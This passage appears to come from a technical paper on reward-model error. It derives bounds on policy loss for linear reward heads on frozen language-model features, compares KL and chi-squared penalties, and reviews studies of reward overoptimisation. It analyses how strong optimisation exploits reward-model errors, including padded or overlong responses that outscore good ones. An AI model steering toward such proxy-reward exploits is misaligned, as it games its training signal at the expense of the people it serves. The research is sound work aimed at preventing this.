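For the error to grow with the number of features, the responses would have to differ in many directions. If all feature differences lie in a subspace of r dimensions, r replaces d in both bounds. With a million responses, the hidden reward exceeds 2ε∞ only if r is above about 440. If r is 100, the formula gives a hidden reward of less than ε∞, and an optimal design limits the coverage factor to 10.

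The good response would also have to be isolated. In the construction, its features are nearly perpendicular to those of every other response, and no other response is any good. But a good answer to a question can usually be reworded in many ways and still be good. If one response in a thousand is good, a learner that tries a few thousand at random will almost certainly find one, whatever the features look like.

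Finally, the worst case requires coordinated residuals. The upper bound assumes that they all push the score of some response in the same direction. In the lower bound, they cancel the linear part of the reward exactly on every response except one. If they had independent random signs, they would mostly average out. With 35,000 evenly weighted queries and d = 4,096, they would typically shift a score by less than 0.5ε∞, compared with up to 91ε∞ in the worst case. Systematic errors, such as a length preference that reverses for some prompts, don't average out this way.

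Even then, the factor matters only if something searches for the highest reward. Lattimore and colleagues point out that in ordinary supervised learning, where error is measured as the average squared error on the training distribution, the error is of order d/n + ε∞², so d does not multiply the approximation error. In the example with a million responses, if all the responses are equally likely, predicting zero for every one gives a root-mean-square error of 0.006ε∞. But a policy that relies on this prediction almost certainly misses the response with a reward of 6.09ε∞.

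Lattimore and colleagues also define a quantity λ that replaces √d for a particular set of features. Among all heads whose scores on q queried responses lie between −1 and 1, the largest score that any head can give to any response measures how far errors on the queried responses can grow elsewhere. λ is the smallest value of this maximum over all choices of q responses. No learner limited to q queries can guarantee every reward to within ε∞(1 + λ), but q queries are enough for any tolerance above ε∞(1 + 2λ). Finding the best q responses is hard, but for a given choice, developers could compute the maximum over a list of candidate responses without labels, using one linear program per candidate.

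Chan and colleagues tested linear bandit algorithms on nonlinear rewards, though not on language models. In one dataset of 21,263 superconducting materials with 81 features each, the algorithms searched for the material with the highest critical temperature. When they made one query at a time, they did better than a method that ignored the features. But they levelled off at materials with a critical temperature of about 120 K, while the best in the dataset reaches 185 K. The linear model may explain this gap, but so may the noise, which had a standard deviation of 100 K.

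Another of their experiments helps show whether adding features is worth the larger √d. A randomly initialised neural network assigned rewards to 16,384 binary strings. A linear model explained 70% of the variance with 14 features, and 87% with 210 features that included products of pairs. The larger set reduced the root-mean-square residual by about a third but made √d almost four times as large, so the product of the two rose by a factor of 2.5. The larger set still had clearly lower regret within a few hundred queries, although it should have done worse if loss followed that product. In this case the better fit mattered more than the number of features, but explained variance measures average error, so the experiment does not test the worst-case bound directly.

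## Small average error under strong optimisation

Developers can estimate ε₂ but not ε∞, so a guarantee in terms of ε₂ would be more useful to them than a worst-case bound. Such a guarantee exists, but it weakens as the policy moves away from the reference policy and can become worthless under strong optimisation.

### From average error to policy loss

Let w(x,y) = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) be the factor by which a policy π makes a response more likely. An average over π equals an average over π_ref weighted by w. If η is the residual of the head that attains ε₂, Cauchy-Schwarz gives

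|E_π[η]| = |E_ref[wη]| ≤ √(E_ref[w²]) √(E_ref[η²]) = ε₂√(1 + χ²),

where χ² = E_ref[(w − 1)²] is the chi-squared divergence of π from π_ref. For a policy that keeps only the third of responses with the highest scores, 1 + χ² is 3, and its expected score is off by at most 1.7ε₂. For a policy that keeps only the top thousandth, the limit is 32ε₂. If preference training arrives at a different head, the same bound holds with that head's own root-mean-square error, which is at least ε₂.

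The bound on policy loss uses the same split as the worst-case argument. Each of the two outer brackets is now at most ε₂√(1 + χ²), with χ² computed for the best policy in one and for the learned policy in the other.

Best-of-N sampling can return a response y only if at least one of the N draws is y, which happens with probability at most Nπ_ref(y|x). So w never exceeds N, 1 + χ² is at most N, and the expected score is off by at most √N ε₂. With ε₂ = 0.1 and N = 100, the bound is 1. When no two responses have the same score, 1 + χ² is exactly N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2, which lowers the bound to 0.71. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that on some problems the loss of best-of-N grows like √N ε₂, up to logarithms.

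On most problems the error is smaller, because best-of-N and the KL-regularised policy both reweight the reference policy by score alone. If the head overrates some responses and underrates others with the same score, these errors average out. The damage occurs when the average error differs from one score to another.

### A reward that is 98% linear

A small model shows how this happens. Suppose there is one prompt, and a feature z that has a standard normal distribution under the reference policy. It could measure how detailed a response is compared with the average. The true reward is

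r* = z − c(z² − 1), with c = 0.1.

More detail improves a response up to z = 5 and makes it worse after that. Under the reference policy, z and z² − 1 are uncorrelated and have variances 1 and 2, so the best least-squares linear reward is z itself. It explains 1/(1 + 2c²) = 98% of the variance of the true reward, and ε₂ is c√2, or 0.14. (Preference training on pairs from the reference policy would give a slope about 1% lower, which makes little difference here.)

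Optimising the score z under a KL penalty of strength β multiplies the normal density by exp(z/β). The result is a normal distribution with the same variance and an expected score of m = 1/β. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is m²/2, and its expected true reward is m − cm².

| β | KL | Expected score | Expected true reward | Bound on the gap, ε₂√(1 + χ²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.23 |
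| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.04 |
| 0.2 | 12.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 38,000 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 10 | 0 | 7 × 10²⁰ |
| 0.05 | 200 | 20 | −20 | far larger still |

The true reward peaks at 2.5 when KL is 12.5, close to the 2.6 of the best single response. The true reward then falls back to zero at KL 50, while the score keeps rising.

Test data from the reference policy would give almost no warning. That policy produces a response with z above 5 about once in 3.5 million draws, so a sample of 300,000 has a 92% chance of containing none.

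The bound is reasonable for light optimisation but becomes useless well before the true reward peaks, because here 1 + χ² equals exp(2KL). It is tighter for best-of-N. With N = 100, the selected response has an average z of 2.51, and its score exceeds its true reward by 0.55 on average, while the bound computed from the exact χ² is 1.0.

In the example, z can take any value, so the linear head is unbounded and ε∞ is infinite. Restricting z to the range from −10 to 10 bounds the head, makes ε∞ finite and leaves the peak almost unchanged. As β goes to zero, the policy then concentrates on z = 10, where the score is 10 and the true reward is 0.1.

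### Measured curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. In the example, the expected true reward is d(√2 − 2cd). Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, fitted a curve of the same form to best-of-N sampling with real reward models:

true reward = d(a − bd).

For reinforcement learning with PPO, they found that d(a − b log d) fitted better. The example does not reproduce this difference, since its KL-regularised policy follows the best-of-N curve exactly. Best-of-N itself follows the curve closely. For N = 10, 100 and 1,000, the average true rewards are 1.37, 1.96 and 2.28, and the curve gives 1.39, 1.97 and 2.26.

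Gao and colleagues also used a gold reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human annotators. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, always marking the response with the higher gold score as better. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels and then optimised against the proxies. They chose the formula for best-of-N after seeing data up to N = 1,000, then found that it still fitted at N = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10.

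In their experiments with a fixed amount of data, b fell smoothly as the proxy grew, as one would expect if larger models have less approximation error. But more data also raised gold scores and reduced the decline, so estimation error must account for part of it. The proxies were neural networks rather than linear heads on frozen features, and the similar shape of the curves does not show that approximation error caused the decline.

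Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold reward always rises with the proxy. Such noise reduces the gain but can't explain the decline. They attribute the decline mainly to the proxy failing outside its training distribution. For example, a proxy may learn to prefer longer answers because length and quality go together in the training data. The linear head in the Gaussian example fails in the same way.

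"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports that the KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score, and that its effect resembled stopping training early. The paper warns that this result could depend heavily on hyperparameters. The Gaussian example behaves similarly, because β only determines where on the curve the policy ends up.

These models are old, but later work has found similar curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to DPO and similar methods. When GPT-4's judgements were used in place of the true reward, the formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL.

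Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) report the most recent measurement in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and, as proxies, fully fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-N reached at any N.

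This peak grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, this fit had an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for a fit to √M. A fit to log M did about as well for that proxy, at 0.990, but was significantly worse for the two larger ones. Drawing the labels from the Bradley-Terry model changed about a third of them and lowered R² to between 0.947 and 0.963.

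Aouad and colleagues explain the slow growth without any approximation error. In their theory, every response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ, so comparisons carry no information about responses outside the dataset. They prove that no method can then gain more than

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL budget and p is the chance that a given response is relevant to the prompt. They conclude that developers should increase the KL budget roughly in line with log(pM). A larger budget than that risks overoptimisation.

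Approximation error and limited data can therefore produce similar curves, but if the data are the limit, the peak keeps rising as M grows, whereas approximation error would eventually stop it. The fit shows no clear ceiling up to 300,000 comparisons. However, doubling the data at that point raises √(log M) by less than 3%, so a ceiling would be hard to detect. Reward models with frozen features would probably reach a ceiling sooner, but the experiment did not include any.

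### Low test error and high regret

The Gaussian example depends on a particular form of the true reward. Lukas Fluri and colleagues ask when low test error guarantees a good policy for any reward in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025). They measure test error as the mean absolute error divided by the range of the true reward. They measure regret as the gap in expected return between the best policy and the learned one, divided by the gap between the best and worst policies. They call a data distribution safe if every reward model with test error of at most ε leads to a policy with regret below a chosen limit L.

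Their positive result is that any distribution that gives every response some probability is safe if ε is small enough. For a single prompt and a single response, it is enough that

ε < L × p_min/√2,

where p_min is the probability of the rarest response. They show that this condition cannot be relaxed by more than a factor of √2. If the rarest response has a probability of one in a million and the regret must stay below 0.1, the test error has to be below 0.00000007. For a language model, whose rarest responses are far less likely than that, no realistic test could confirm such a low error.

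The negative results follow from a construction. Suppose a bad policy uses only responses that together have a probability of at most ε in the data. A reward model can give these responses the highest scores and be correct everywhere else. Its test error is small, but optimising it produces the bad policy. If there are at least 1/ε such policies with no responses in common, then every data distribution gives one of them a probability of at most ε, so no distribution rules out this failure. For a test error of 1%, a hundred bad policies are enough. Fluri and colleagues argue that this is realistic for chatbots, since a harmful answer can be written in many styles or languages, some of which will be rare in the training data.

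Using ε₂ instead of the mean absolute error makes the test stricter, because squaring gives more weight to rare, large errors. But if ε₂ is 1% of the reward range, the reward model can still be wrong by the full range on responses with a total probability of one in 10,000.

These theorems allow for every possible reward model, including ones that training would never produce. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge this and expect deep learning to do better than the worst case. A linear head is also more constrained than an arbitrary reward model, since it can't raise the score of one response without changing the scores of others with similar features. The positive result therefore applies to linear heads, but the negative results may not.

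Even so, a linear head with a single feature can fail this way. In the earlier padded-answer example, the head that is best on average has a mean absolute error of 0.0002% of the reward range, yet the policy that maximises its score has the largest possible regret.

Fluri and colleagues extend the negative result to regularised training. The regularised policy can still have high regret if a deterministic worst policy uses only responses that are rare enough in the data, where the threshold depends on the strength of the penalty. In the padded-answer example, a KL penalty with β = 0.2 limits the probability of the padded answer to 4%, but with β = 0.1 the policy produces it 99.9% of the time. The change is abrupt because the penalty for concentrating on a response grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. The padded answer scores 2 above the good one, and at β = 0.1 this advantage multiplies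 its relative probability by e²⁰, or 485 million, which more than makes up for a starting probability of one in a million.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A policy can sometimes exploit an error while staying very close to the reference policy in KL. Suppose a response has a probability of 10⁻¹² under the reference policy and the head overrates it by 100,000. This error contributes only 0.1 to the root-mean-square error. A policy that produces the response once in a thousand draws, and otherwise follows the reference policy, has a KL divergence of 0.02. Its expected score is 100 higher, with no gain in true reward.

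This example generalises to any error with a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than exponentially in t. Let p be that probability, and let a policy produce responses with errors that large with probability q. The KL divergence is at most about q log(1/p), while the score rises by about qt. With a heavy tail, log(1/p) becomes negligible compared with t for large t, so a suitable q makes the divergence arbitrarily small and the gain in score arbitrarily large. No limit on KL divergence above zero therefore bounds the expected error, even if ε₂ is finite. Kwa and colleagues studied heavy-tailed reward errors under a KL penalty in 2024.

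A bounded linear head does not meet this condition. Its scores lie between −LB and LB, given the earlier limits L and B on the lengths of features and heads. If the true reward is also bounded, the errors are too. Language models usually normalise their last hidden state, which keeps the features bounded.

When errors lie between −V and V, the KL divergence does limit the change in expected error. Moving from the reference policy to a policy with divergence K from it changes the expected error by at most V√(2K). The proof follows that of the σ√(2K) limit of Aouad and colleagues, using Hoeffding's lemma instead of the normal distribution. With V = 1 and K = 0.02, the change is at most 0.2.

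However, this guarantee depends on the largest error, which is unknown. It also becomes trivial once K reaches 2, because the error can never change by more than 2V anyway. The padded answer has a bounded error, yet its policy at β = 0.1 has a KL divergence of nearly 14. Boundedness therefore rules out unlimited error at tiny KL, but it gives no protection at the KL values that training can reach.

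### Penalising χ² instead

Since χ² appears in the bound and KL does not, an obvious remedy is to penalise χ². Let the policy maximise E[r̂] − (β/2)χ², where r̂ is a head with root-mean-square error ε₂. Write C for 1 + χ², with C* for the policy we want to compete with and Ĉ for the learned policy. Because the learned policy maximises the penalised score, it falls short of the other policy's score by at most (β/2)(C* − Ĉ). Adding the two error terms gives

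policy loss ≤ ε₂√C* + (β/2)C* + [ε₂√Ĉ − (β/2)Ĉ].

The last bracket is never larger than ε₂²/(2β), whatever the learned policy is, because the penalty eventually grows faster than the possible error. With β = ε₂/√C*, the whole bound becomes

policy loss ≤ 2ε₂√C*.

Like pessimism over heads, this removes the learned policy's coverage from the bound, but it needs ε₂ where the widened confidence set needed ε∞.

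Huang and colleagues prove a bound with the same three terms, up to constants, for an algorithm that needs no training. It draws many responses from the reference policy and accepts each with a probability that depends on its score, so that the output approximately follows the χ²-regularised policy. Unlike best-of-N, the algorithm sets the strength of the penalty separately from the number of samples, so drawing more samples does not increase overoptimisation. In an experiment on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while the new algorithm's accuracy did not fall.

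No method can do much better in general. Suppose a prompt has 100 equally likely responses with identical features. One has a true reward of 1 and the rest have 0. The best head gives them all the same score, and ε₂ is 0.0995. A policy that always picks the good response has C* = 100, so ε₂√C* is 0.995. Any method that uses only the scores can do no better than guessing, and loses 0.99 on average. Huang and colleagues prove a general lower bound of ε₂√C*/4 on the loss. The example shows that frozen features can cause a loss of this size through approximation error alone.

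Best-of-N has a worse guarantee because N must be large enough to find a good response but small enough to avoid exploiting errors. Even with the best N, Huang and colleagues prove that on some problems the loss is of order ε₂^(2/3), up to logarithms, which is larger than ε₂ when ε₂ is small. If rewards range from 0 to 1, ε₂ = 0.01 and C* = 10, their bound for best-of-N is about 0.31 at N = 440, assuming its unspecified constant is 1, while the bound for the χ² penalty is 0.06.

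These results require bounded rewards and a known reward error under the reference policy. They don't require realizability, so they apply to a bounded linear head that cannot represent the true reward. Choosing the best β requires knowing both ε₂ and C*, and C* is defined for a policy the developers don't have yet.

A χ² penalty is safe over a much wider range of β than a KL penalty, although the two penalties are not on the same scale. In the Gaussian example with β = 0.1, the χ²-regularised policy has an expected true reward of 1.6, compared with 0 for the KL-regularised policy. With β = 0.001, the values are 2.3 and −99,000. The guarantee for the χ²-regularised policy is still modest in this example. If the comparison policy is the KL-regularised policy at β = 1, which has a true reward of 0.9, the guarantee ensures a true reward of at least 0.43. If the comparison policy is the one at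 the peak, C* is about 72 billion and the guarantee gives no useful bound.

A similar penalty works during training. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) replaces log w in the DPO loss with w + log w, which amounts to penalising χ² and KL together. If rewards range from 0 to R, the optimal policy under the combined penalty makes no response more than about 1 + R/β times as likely as it is under the reference policy, compared with up to exp(R/β) times under KL alone. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these factors are 11 and 22,000.

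On a summarisation task with β = 0.005, the win rate of DPO fell from 14.7% after one pass through the data to 0.5% after four, while that of the new method stayed between 50% and 53%. With the more usual β = 0.05 and one pass, the win rates were similar, at 55.8% for DPO and 56.5% for the new method. So the new method's main advantage was robustness to settings that people would normally avoid. The paper's theorem also assumes realizability, so unlike the results for a given reward model, it does not cover a linear head with approximation error.

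### Accuracy at the top

Under strong optimisation, the policy depends mostly on the highest-scoring responses, so errors there matter most. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise under simplifying assumptions. The true reward is uniform between 0 and 1 under the reference policy, and the learned reward u is a function f of the true reward, with the same distribution. The KL divergence then depends only on β. The win rate against the reference policy is the average of f⁻¹(u), the true reward of a response with learned reward u, weighted by exp(u/β).

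The formula gives these win rates for different kinds of error. Zhang, Wang and colleagues plot several similar cases, and the last row adds another.

| Ranking by the learned reward | KL 1.3 | KL 2.9 | KL 5.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct everywhere | 90% | 98% | 99.9% |
| Top 10% correct, the rest reversed | 64% | 97% | 99.9% |
| Top 10% reversed, the rest correct | 89% | 92% | 90% |
| Top half reversed, the rest correct | 60% | 52% | 50% |
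| Worst 1% placed above everything else | 81% | 60% | 1% |

A reward model that ranks the top 10% of responses correctly and the other 90% backwards does badly under light optimisation, but at a KL divergence of 2.9 it does nearly as well as a perfect one. *Chasing the Tail* concludes that preventing overoptimisation depends on accuracy in the high-reward region, and that ranking good responses correctly is enough.

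The last two rows qualify this conclusion. Confusing excellent responses with very good ones does little harm, because the policy still picks very good ones. The serious failures come from bad responses with top scores. Under the paper's assumptions, this can't happen if the reward model ranks the top 10% correctly, since no other response can score in the top 10%. A linear head generally doesn't satisfy these assumptions, because it can give different scores to responses with the same true reward. It could rank all the excellent responses in the right order and still score a padded response above them. Developers would therefore need to check the highest-scoring responses, not only the ones known to be good.

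The paper's experiments use a different type of reward model. GPT-4.1 writes a list of criteria for each prompt, and a smaller model checks which ones a response meets. To score strong responses more accurately, GPT-4.1 then compares pairs of them and adds criteria that distinguish them. The policy model is Qwen3-8B-Base, and the table shows how often its responses after training beat those of Qwen3-8B.

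| Criteria based on | General prompts | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt only | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| One pair of good responses | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| One pair of great responses | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Four diverse pairs of great responses | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

Criteria from great responses worked better than criteria from good ones in every domain. GPT-4.1 both wrote the criteria and judged the results, which could favour the method. But scores also rose on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with expert-written criteria, from 0.300 in the first row to 0.351 in the last. The great responses came from a stronger model than the good ones, so some of the gain may reflect better knowledge of what an answer should contain rather than finer distinctions among the best responses.

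## How well pretrained features fit rewards

The bounds above require a value for ε∞ or ε₂, which depends on how much information a language model's hidden states contain about what people prefer. Theory gives some reason to expect a good fit, but the few direct measurements, mostly on small models, are less encouraging.

### What next-word prediction requires of the hidden state

A language model gives the next word w a probability proportional to exp(fᵀv_w), where f is the last hidden state and v_w is a vector that the model stores for the word. The log-odds between two words are therefore linear in f:

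log(p(w)/p(w′)) = fᵀ(v_w − v_w′).

Suppose we append the question "Is this a good answer?" to a response. The model's log-odds of "yes" over "no" are a linear function of its final hidden state, with θ = v_yes − v_no. If the true reward equalled those log-odds, a linear head on that hidden state would have no approximation error. In practice, people's judgements differ from the model's, and the error depends on how closely some other θ can fit them.

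Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, turn this idea into a theorem about text classification. They call a task natural if a linear function of the true next-word probabilities solves it with a loss of at most τ, using weights no larger than B. For example, the words likely to follow "This movie is" reveal whether a film review is positive. If a language model's next-word loss is within e of the lowest possible, its predicted probabilities solve the task with a loss of at most

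τ + B√(2e/γ),

where γ is roughly the share of the pretraining text that resembles the task's inputs.

The bound is too weak to give a useful number. If the telling words have a combined probability of 10%, B must be at least 10 for the score to separate the classes by the usual margin of 1. With γ = 0.01, the second term falls below 0.1 only if e is below 0.0000005 nats per word (a nat is the unit of log-loss with natural logarithms). Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on real text precisely enough to check whether e is that small.

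The theorem also concerns a vector with one entry for every word in the vocabulary, while reward models use the much shorter hidden state f. To connect the two, Saunshi and colleagues average the word vectors v_w, weighted by their predicted probabilities, and prove a similar bound for this average. They show that the average is a linear function of f if the logarithm of the softmax normaliser is quadratic in f. In GPT-2, the best linear fit left between 18% and 39% of the average's squared length unexplained, depending on the dataset.

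The hidden states did better than the averages that the theorem covers. A linear classifier on frozen GPT-2 states reached 87.5% accuracy on film-review sentiment, compared with 83.3% for the averages. Fine-tuning the whole model reached 91.4%, removing about a third of the remaining errors. On news topics, the frozen states reached 90.7% and fine-tuning reached 94.5%. These are old results for a tiny model, and the tasks are easier than judging a response.

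### Whether pretraining is diverse enough

In *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020) ask when features learned on one set of tasks work on a new task. They assume that every task applies its own head to a shared true feature map. A learner fits a feature map on the training tasks, freezes it, and then fits a head for the new task.

An imperfect feature map h increases the loss even with the best heads. Let D_train(h) be the average increase over the training tasks, and D_new(h) the largest increase on any new task. The training tasks are diverse if every h satisfies

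D_new(h) ≤ D_train(h)/ν + s

with s close to zero and ν not too small. Tripuraneni and colleagues then bound the excess loss on the new task by the pretraining error divided by ν, plus s, plus a term that shrinks like 1/√n with n examples of the new task. With unlimited preference data only the first two terms remain, so they are an upper limit on the approximation error, expressed as a loss.

For linear heads, the condition requires the training heads to cover every direction of feature space. Suppose there are two features and the training heads are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). An error of size e in the second feature adds 0.01e² to the average squared error in training. On a new task with head (0, 1), the same error adds e², which is 100 times as much. The factor 0.01 is the smallest eigenvalue of the training heads' average outer product, and ν is proportional to that eigenvalue.

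*Blessing of Class Diversity in Pre-training* (Zhao, Chen and Du, 2022) applies the condition to word prediction. It treats each word as a class and measures diversity by the smallest singular value of the last linear layer, which holds the word vectors. Anyone with a model's weights can compute this value. A vocabulary of 100,000 words has more than enough vectors to span 4,096 dimensions, but the vectors may still have very little weight in some directions, which would make the smallest singular value small.

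A human-preference reward may not meet the theorem's conditions. Diversity ensures that pretraining identifies the features the reward uses, but the reward must also be linear in those features, which Tripuraneni and colleagues assume and the theorem cannot establish. They also assume that all tasks share one distribution of inputs, whereas responses from an optimised policy can be quite unlike pretraining text. Even if every assumption held, the theorem would bound an average loss, not ε∞.

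Next-word prediction encourages a model to record a property of the text only if the property affects what comes next. In a transformer, the final-layer hidden state at a token affects only the prediction of the next token, because later tokens draw on the layers below it. A fixed marker or an unrelated document follows the end-of-sequence token, so pretraining does little to make the final-layer state at that token distinguish a correct proof from one with a wrong sign. Many reward models compute the reward from this state. It will still contain some information about quality, but how much is an empirical question.

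### A lower bound from log-loss

Preference data can give a lower bound on the approximation error. Suppose the best linear head has an expected log-loss g nats higher than some other model on the same distribution of pairs. Expected log-loss is the entropy of the labels plus the average KL divergence between the true label probabilities and the model's, so every linear head has an average divergence of at least g.

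The function log(1 + eᵘ) has a second derivative of at most ¼. An error of Δ in a reward gap therefore produces a KL divergence of at most Δ²/8, and every linear head satisfies

root-mean-square error in reward gaps ≥ √(8g).

The head that attains ε∞ predicts every gap to within 2ε∞, so ε∞ ≥ √(2g). If the two responses in each pair are independent draws from the reference policy, the same argument gives ε₂ ≥ 2√g. With g = 0.02, the error in reward gaps is at least 0.4, ε∞ is at least 0.2, and ε₂ is at least 0.28.

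The calculation uses the loss of the best head, θ₀, but a fitted head has estimation error. If the model is roughly correct, this error adds about d/(2n) nats to the loss, where n is the number of training comparisons. For d = 4,096 and n = 100,000, that is 0.02, as large as the gap in the example. A million comparisons reduce it to 0.002. The test set can be much smaller, because with 8,000 held-out pairs and preference probabilities near 50%, the sampling error of a gap of 0.02 is about 0.002.

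The labels also have to follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the other model should give each response a single score. A model that takes both responses as input together might do better by predicting intransitive preferences, which a model that scores each response separately can't represent, whatever its features.

No finite test gives an upper bound on ε∞. The other model may make the same mistakes as the linear head, and the pairs may leave out the responses that the head gets wrong. In the A–B–C example, where annotators compare only A with B, g is zero although ε∞ is 0.095. The method also cannot show that ε∞ is very large. A head with zero weights always has a log-loss of log 2, so g is at most 0.69, and the lower bound on ε∞ never exceeds 1.18.

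### What accuracy leaves out

Most experiments report accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. Accuracy depends only on the sign of the predicted reward gap. If the true gap is 3 and the head predicts 0.3, the error of 2.7 leaves accuracy unchanged but raises the log-loss by 0.38 nats. If the true gap is 0.1 and the head predicts −0.1, accuracy on such pairs falls from 52.5% to 47.5%, while the log-loss rises by only 0.005 nats.

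Label noise limits the accuracy of even a perfect model. When all reward gaps are 1, ranking by the true reward matches 73% of the labels. An accuracy of 65% could therefore be close to the maximum or far below it, depending on the reward gaps.

Evaluation mistakes can have larger effects than any of this. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects several in its earlier versions. The paper uses Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a model that passes every token through the same layers four times, and human preference data from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset.

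- Ties: cutting long conversations off at 384 tokens removed the final replies from many pairs, the only part in which the two texts differ. This left 649 of 8,000 test pairs identical. A linear head scored 56.5% when these ties counted as errors and 60.6% when they counted as half correct.
- Leakage: an earlier split put the mirror image of some training pairs in the test set. The linear head then reached 84.5%, compared with 61.5% after the correction.
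- Order: a network that read both replies together reached 94.9% when the preferred reply always came first, and 19.2% when it came second. Averaging its scores over both orders gave 64.7%. A head that scores each response separately cannot have this bias.

### Frozen and trained features on the same backbone

The clearest comparison keeps the backbone, data and loss the same. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) fitted reward models based on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2B to pairs from the Unified-Feedback collection. They trained the backbone and head together in one version, and froze the backbone and trained only a nonlinear head in the other.

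| Accuracy on | Frozen, 40,000 pairs | Trained, 40,000 pairs | Frozen, 400,000 pairs | Trained, 400,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out Unified-Feedback | 63.9% | 68.8% | 63.8% | 72.1% |
| HHH-Alignment | 68.6% | 70.3% | 66.4% | 73.4% |
| MT-Bench | 68.2% | 69.1% | 69.5% | 71.2% |

Ten times as much data improved the trained model by 3.3 points on held-out pairs but did not improve the frozen model. Approximation error would produce this result, but so could a head that was too small or badly trained. Yang and colleagues conclude that the pretrained features alone are not enough for effective preference learning.

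The accuracies give only a rough estimate of g. Suppose both models are calibrated and their predicted reward gaps are normally distributed around zero. An accuracy of 63.8% then corresponds to a log-loss of 0.634, and 72.1% to 0.546. The difference gives g ≈ 0.09, so the root-mean-square error in reward gaps is at least 0.84 and ε∞ is at least 0.42. If each model were instead equally confident about every pair, g would be 0.06 and ε∞ at least 0.35. A linear head should do no better than the nonlinear one with this much data, so these lower bounds apply to it as well.

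An error of ε∞ = 0.4 matters because the guarantee for a policy trained on the best-fitting head then allows a loss of 2ε∞ = 0.8. A response that is better by 0.8 wins 69% of comparisons against the worse one. The coverage term adds at least another 0.8 to the allowed loss, and exactly 0.8 when the coverage factor is 1.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) freezes the language model and updates only the reward head to save computation. It also cites earlier findings that retraining only the last layer can make a neural network more robust. Yang and colleagues' results do not show this benefit. The frozen model did worse on HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench, which contain prompts and responses unlike those in training.

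Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Embeddings*, find a smaller disadvantage for frozen features. They also used Gemma 2B for both the frozen and the trained versions. For the frozen version, they stored the model's embeddings and trained small neural networks or boosted decision trees on them. For the trained version, they used LoRA, which adjusts the backbone through a small number of added weights. A gold reward model labelled 500 to 10,000 pairs of responses to prompts from the Helpful and Harmless dataset, with error rates from about 5% to 45%.

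The frozen version matched the trained one on the Harmless prompts but fell behind on the Helpful prompts, where the trained version gained more from additional and cleaner labels. With few or very noisy labels, the frozen version did at least as well. This fits the division of errors described earlier, since freezing the backbone leaves fewer parameters to estimate but also leaves an approximation error that more labels cannot reduce. On 10,000 pairs, the frozen version's neural network trained in 28 seconds on a CPU, while the LoRA version took 79 minutes on a GPU.

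One could measure ε₂ directly with data of this kind, because the gold reward of every response is known. The training set for each task has 40,000 prompts, with ten responses per prompt and 2,048 features per response. The regression described earlier would take minutes on an ordinary computer. The result would apply to the gold model's reward, which may be easier or harder to fit than human rewards.

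### How much the linear head costs

Both studies used nonlinear heads, so they measure the effect of freezing the features but not the added effect of requiring a linear head. Kirin measures that effect separately, on 8,000 held-out pairs.

| Head on frozen Ouro states | Inputs per reply | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2,048 features | 61.5% |
| Linear | 512 principal components | 62.5% |
| Nonlinear, scores each reply separately | 512 principal components | 64.9% |
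| Nonlinear, reads both replies together | 512 principal components | 65.6% |

On the same 512 inputs, the nonlinear head was 2.3 points more accurate than the linear one (95% interval 1.5 to 3.1). Reading both replies together added 0.7 points (interval 0.0 to 1.4), a difference that is unresolved under a rule Kirin fixed in advance. These results give little evidence that scoring each reply separately is what limits accuracy.

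All these heads are weak, but they capture more than length, since a rule based on the length of the replies and the size of their hidden states reached only 52.9%.

The linear head did better with fewer inputs, which suggests estimation error. With d = 2,048 features and n = 32,000 training pairs, the d/(2n) estimate of that error is 0.032 nats. This is substantial, because a calibrated model with 61.5% accuracy improves on random guessing by only about 0.04 nats. The 61.5% therefore probably understates the accuracy a linear head could reach with unlimited data.

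With trained features, the linear head is no longer a disadvantage. Yang and colleagues propose a method that trains the backbone while preserving its ability to generate text, and they tested it with both kinds of head on RewardBench, a reward-model benchmark covering chat, safety and reasoning. After training on 400,000 pairs, the best linear version scored 71.5 and the best nonlinear one 70.8 with the 2B backbone. With a 7B backbone, the scores were 79.5 and 78.0. Training can apparently move the information into directions that a linear head can use.

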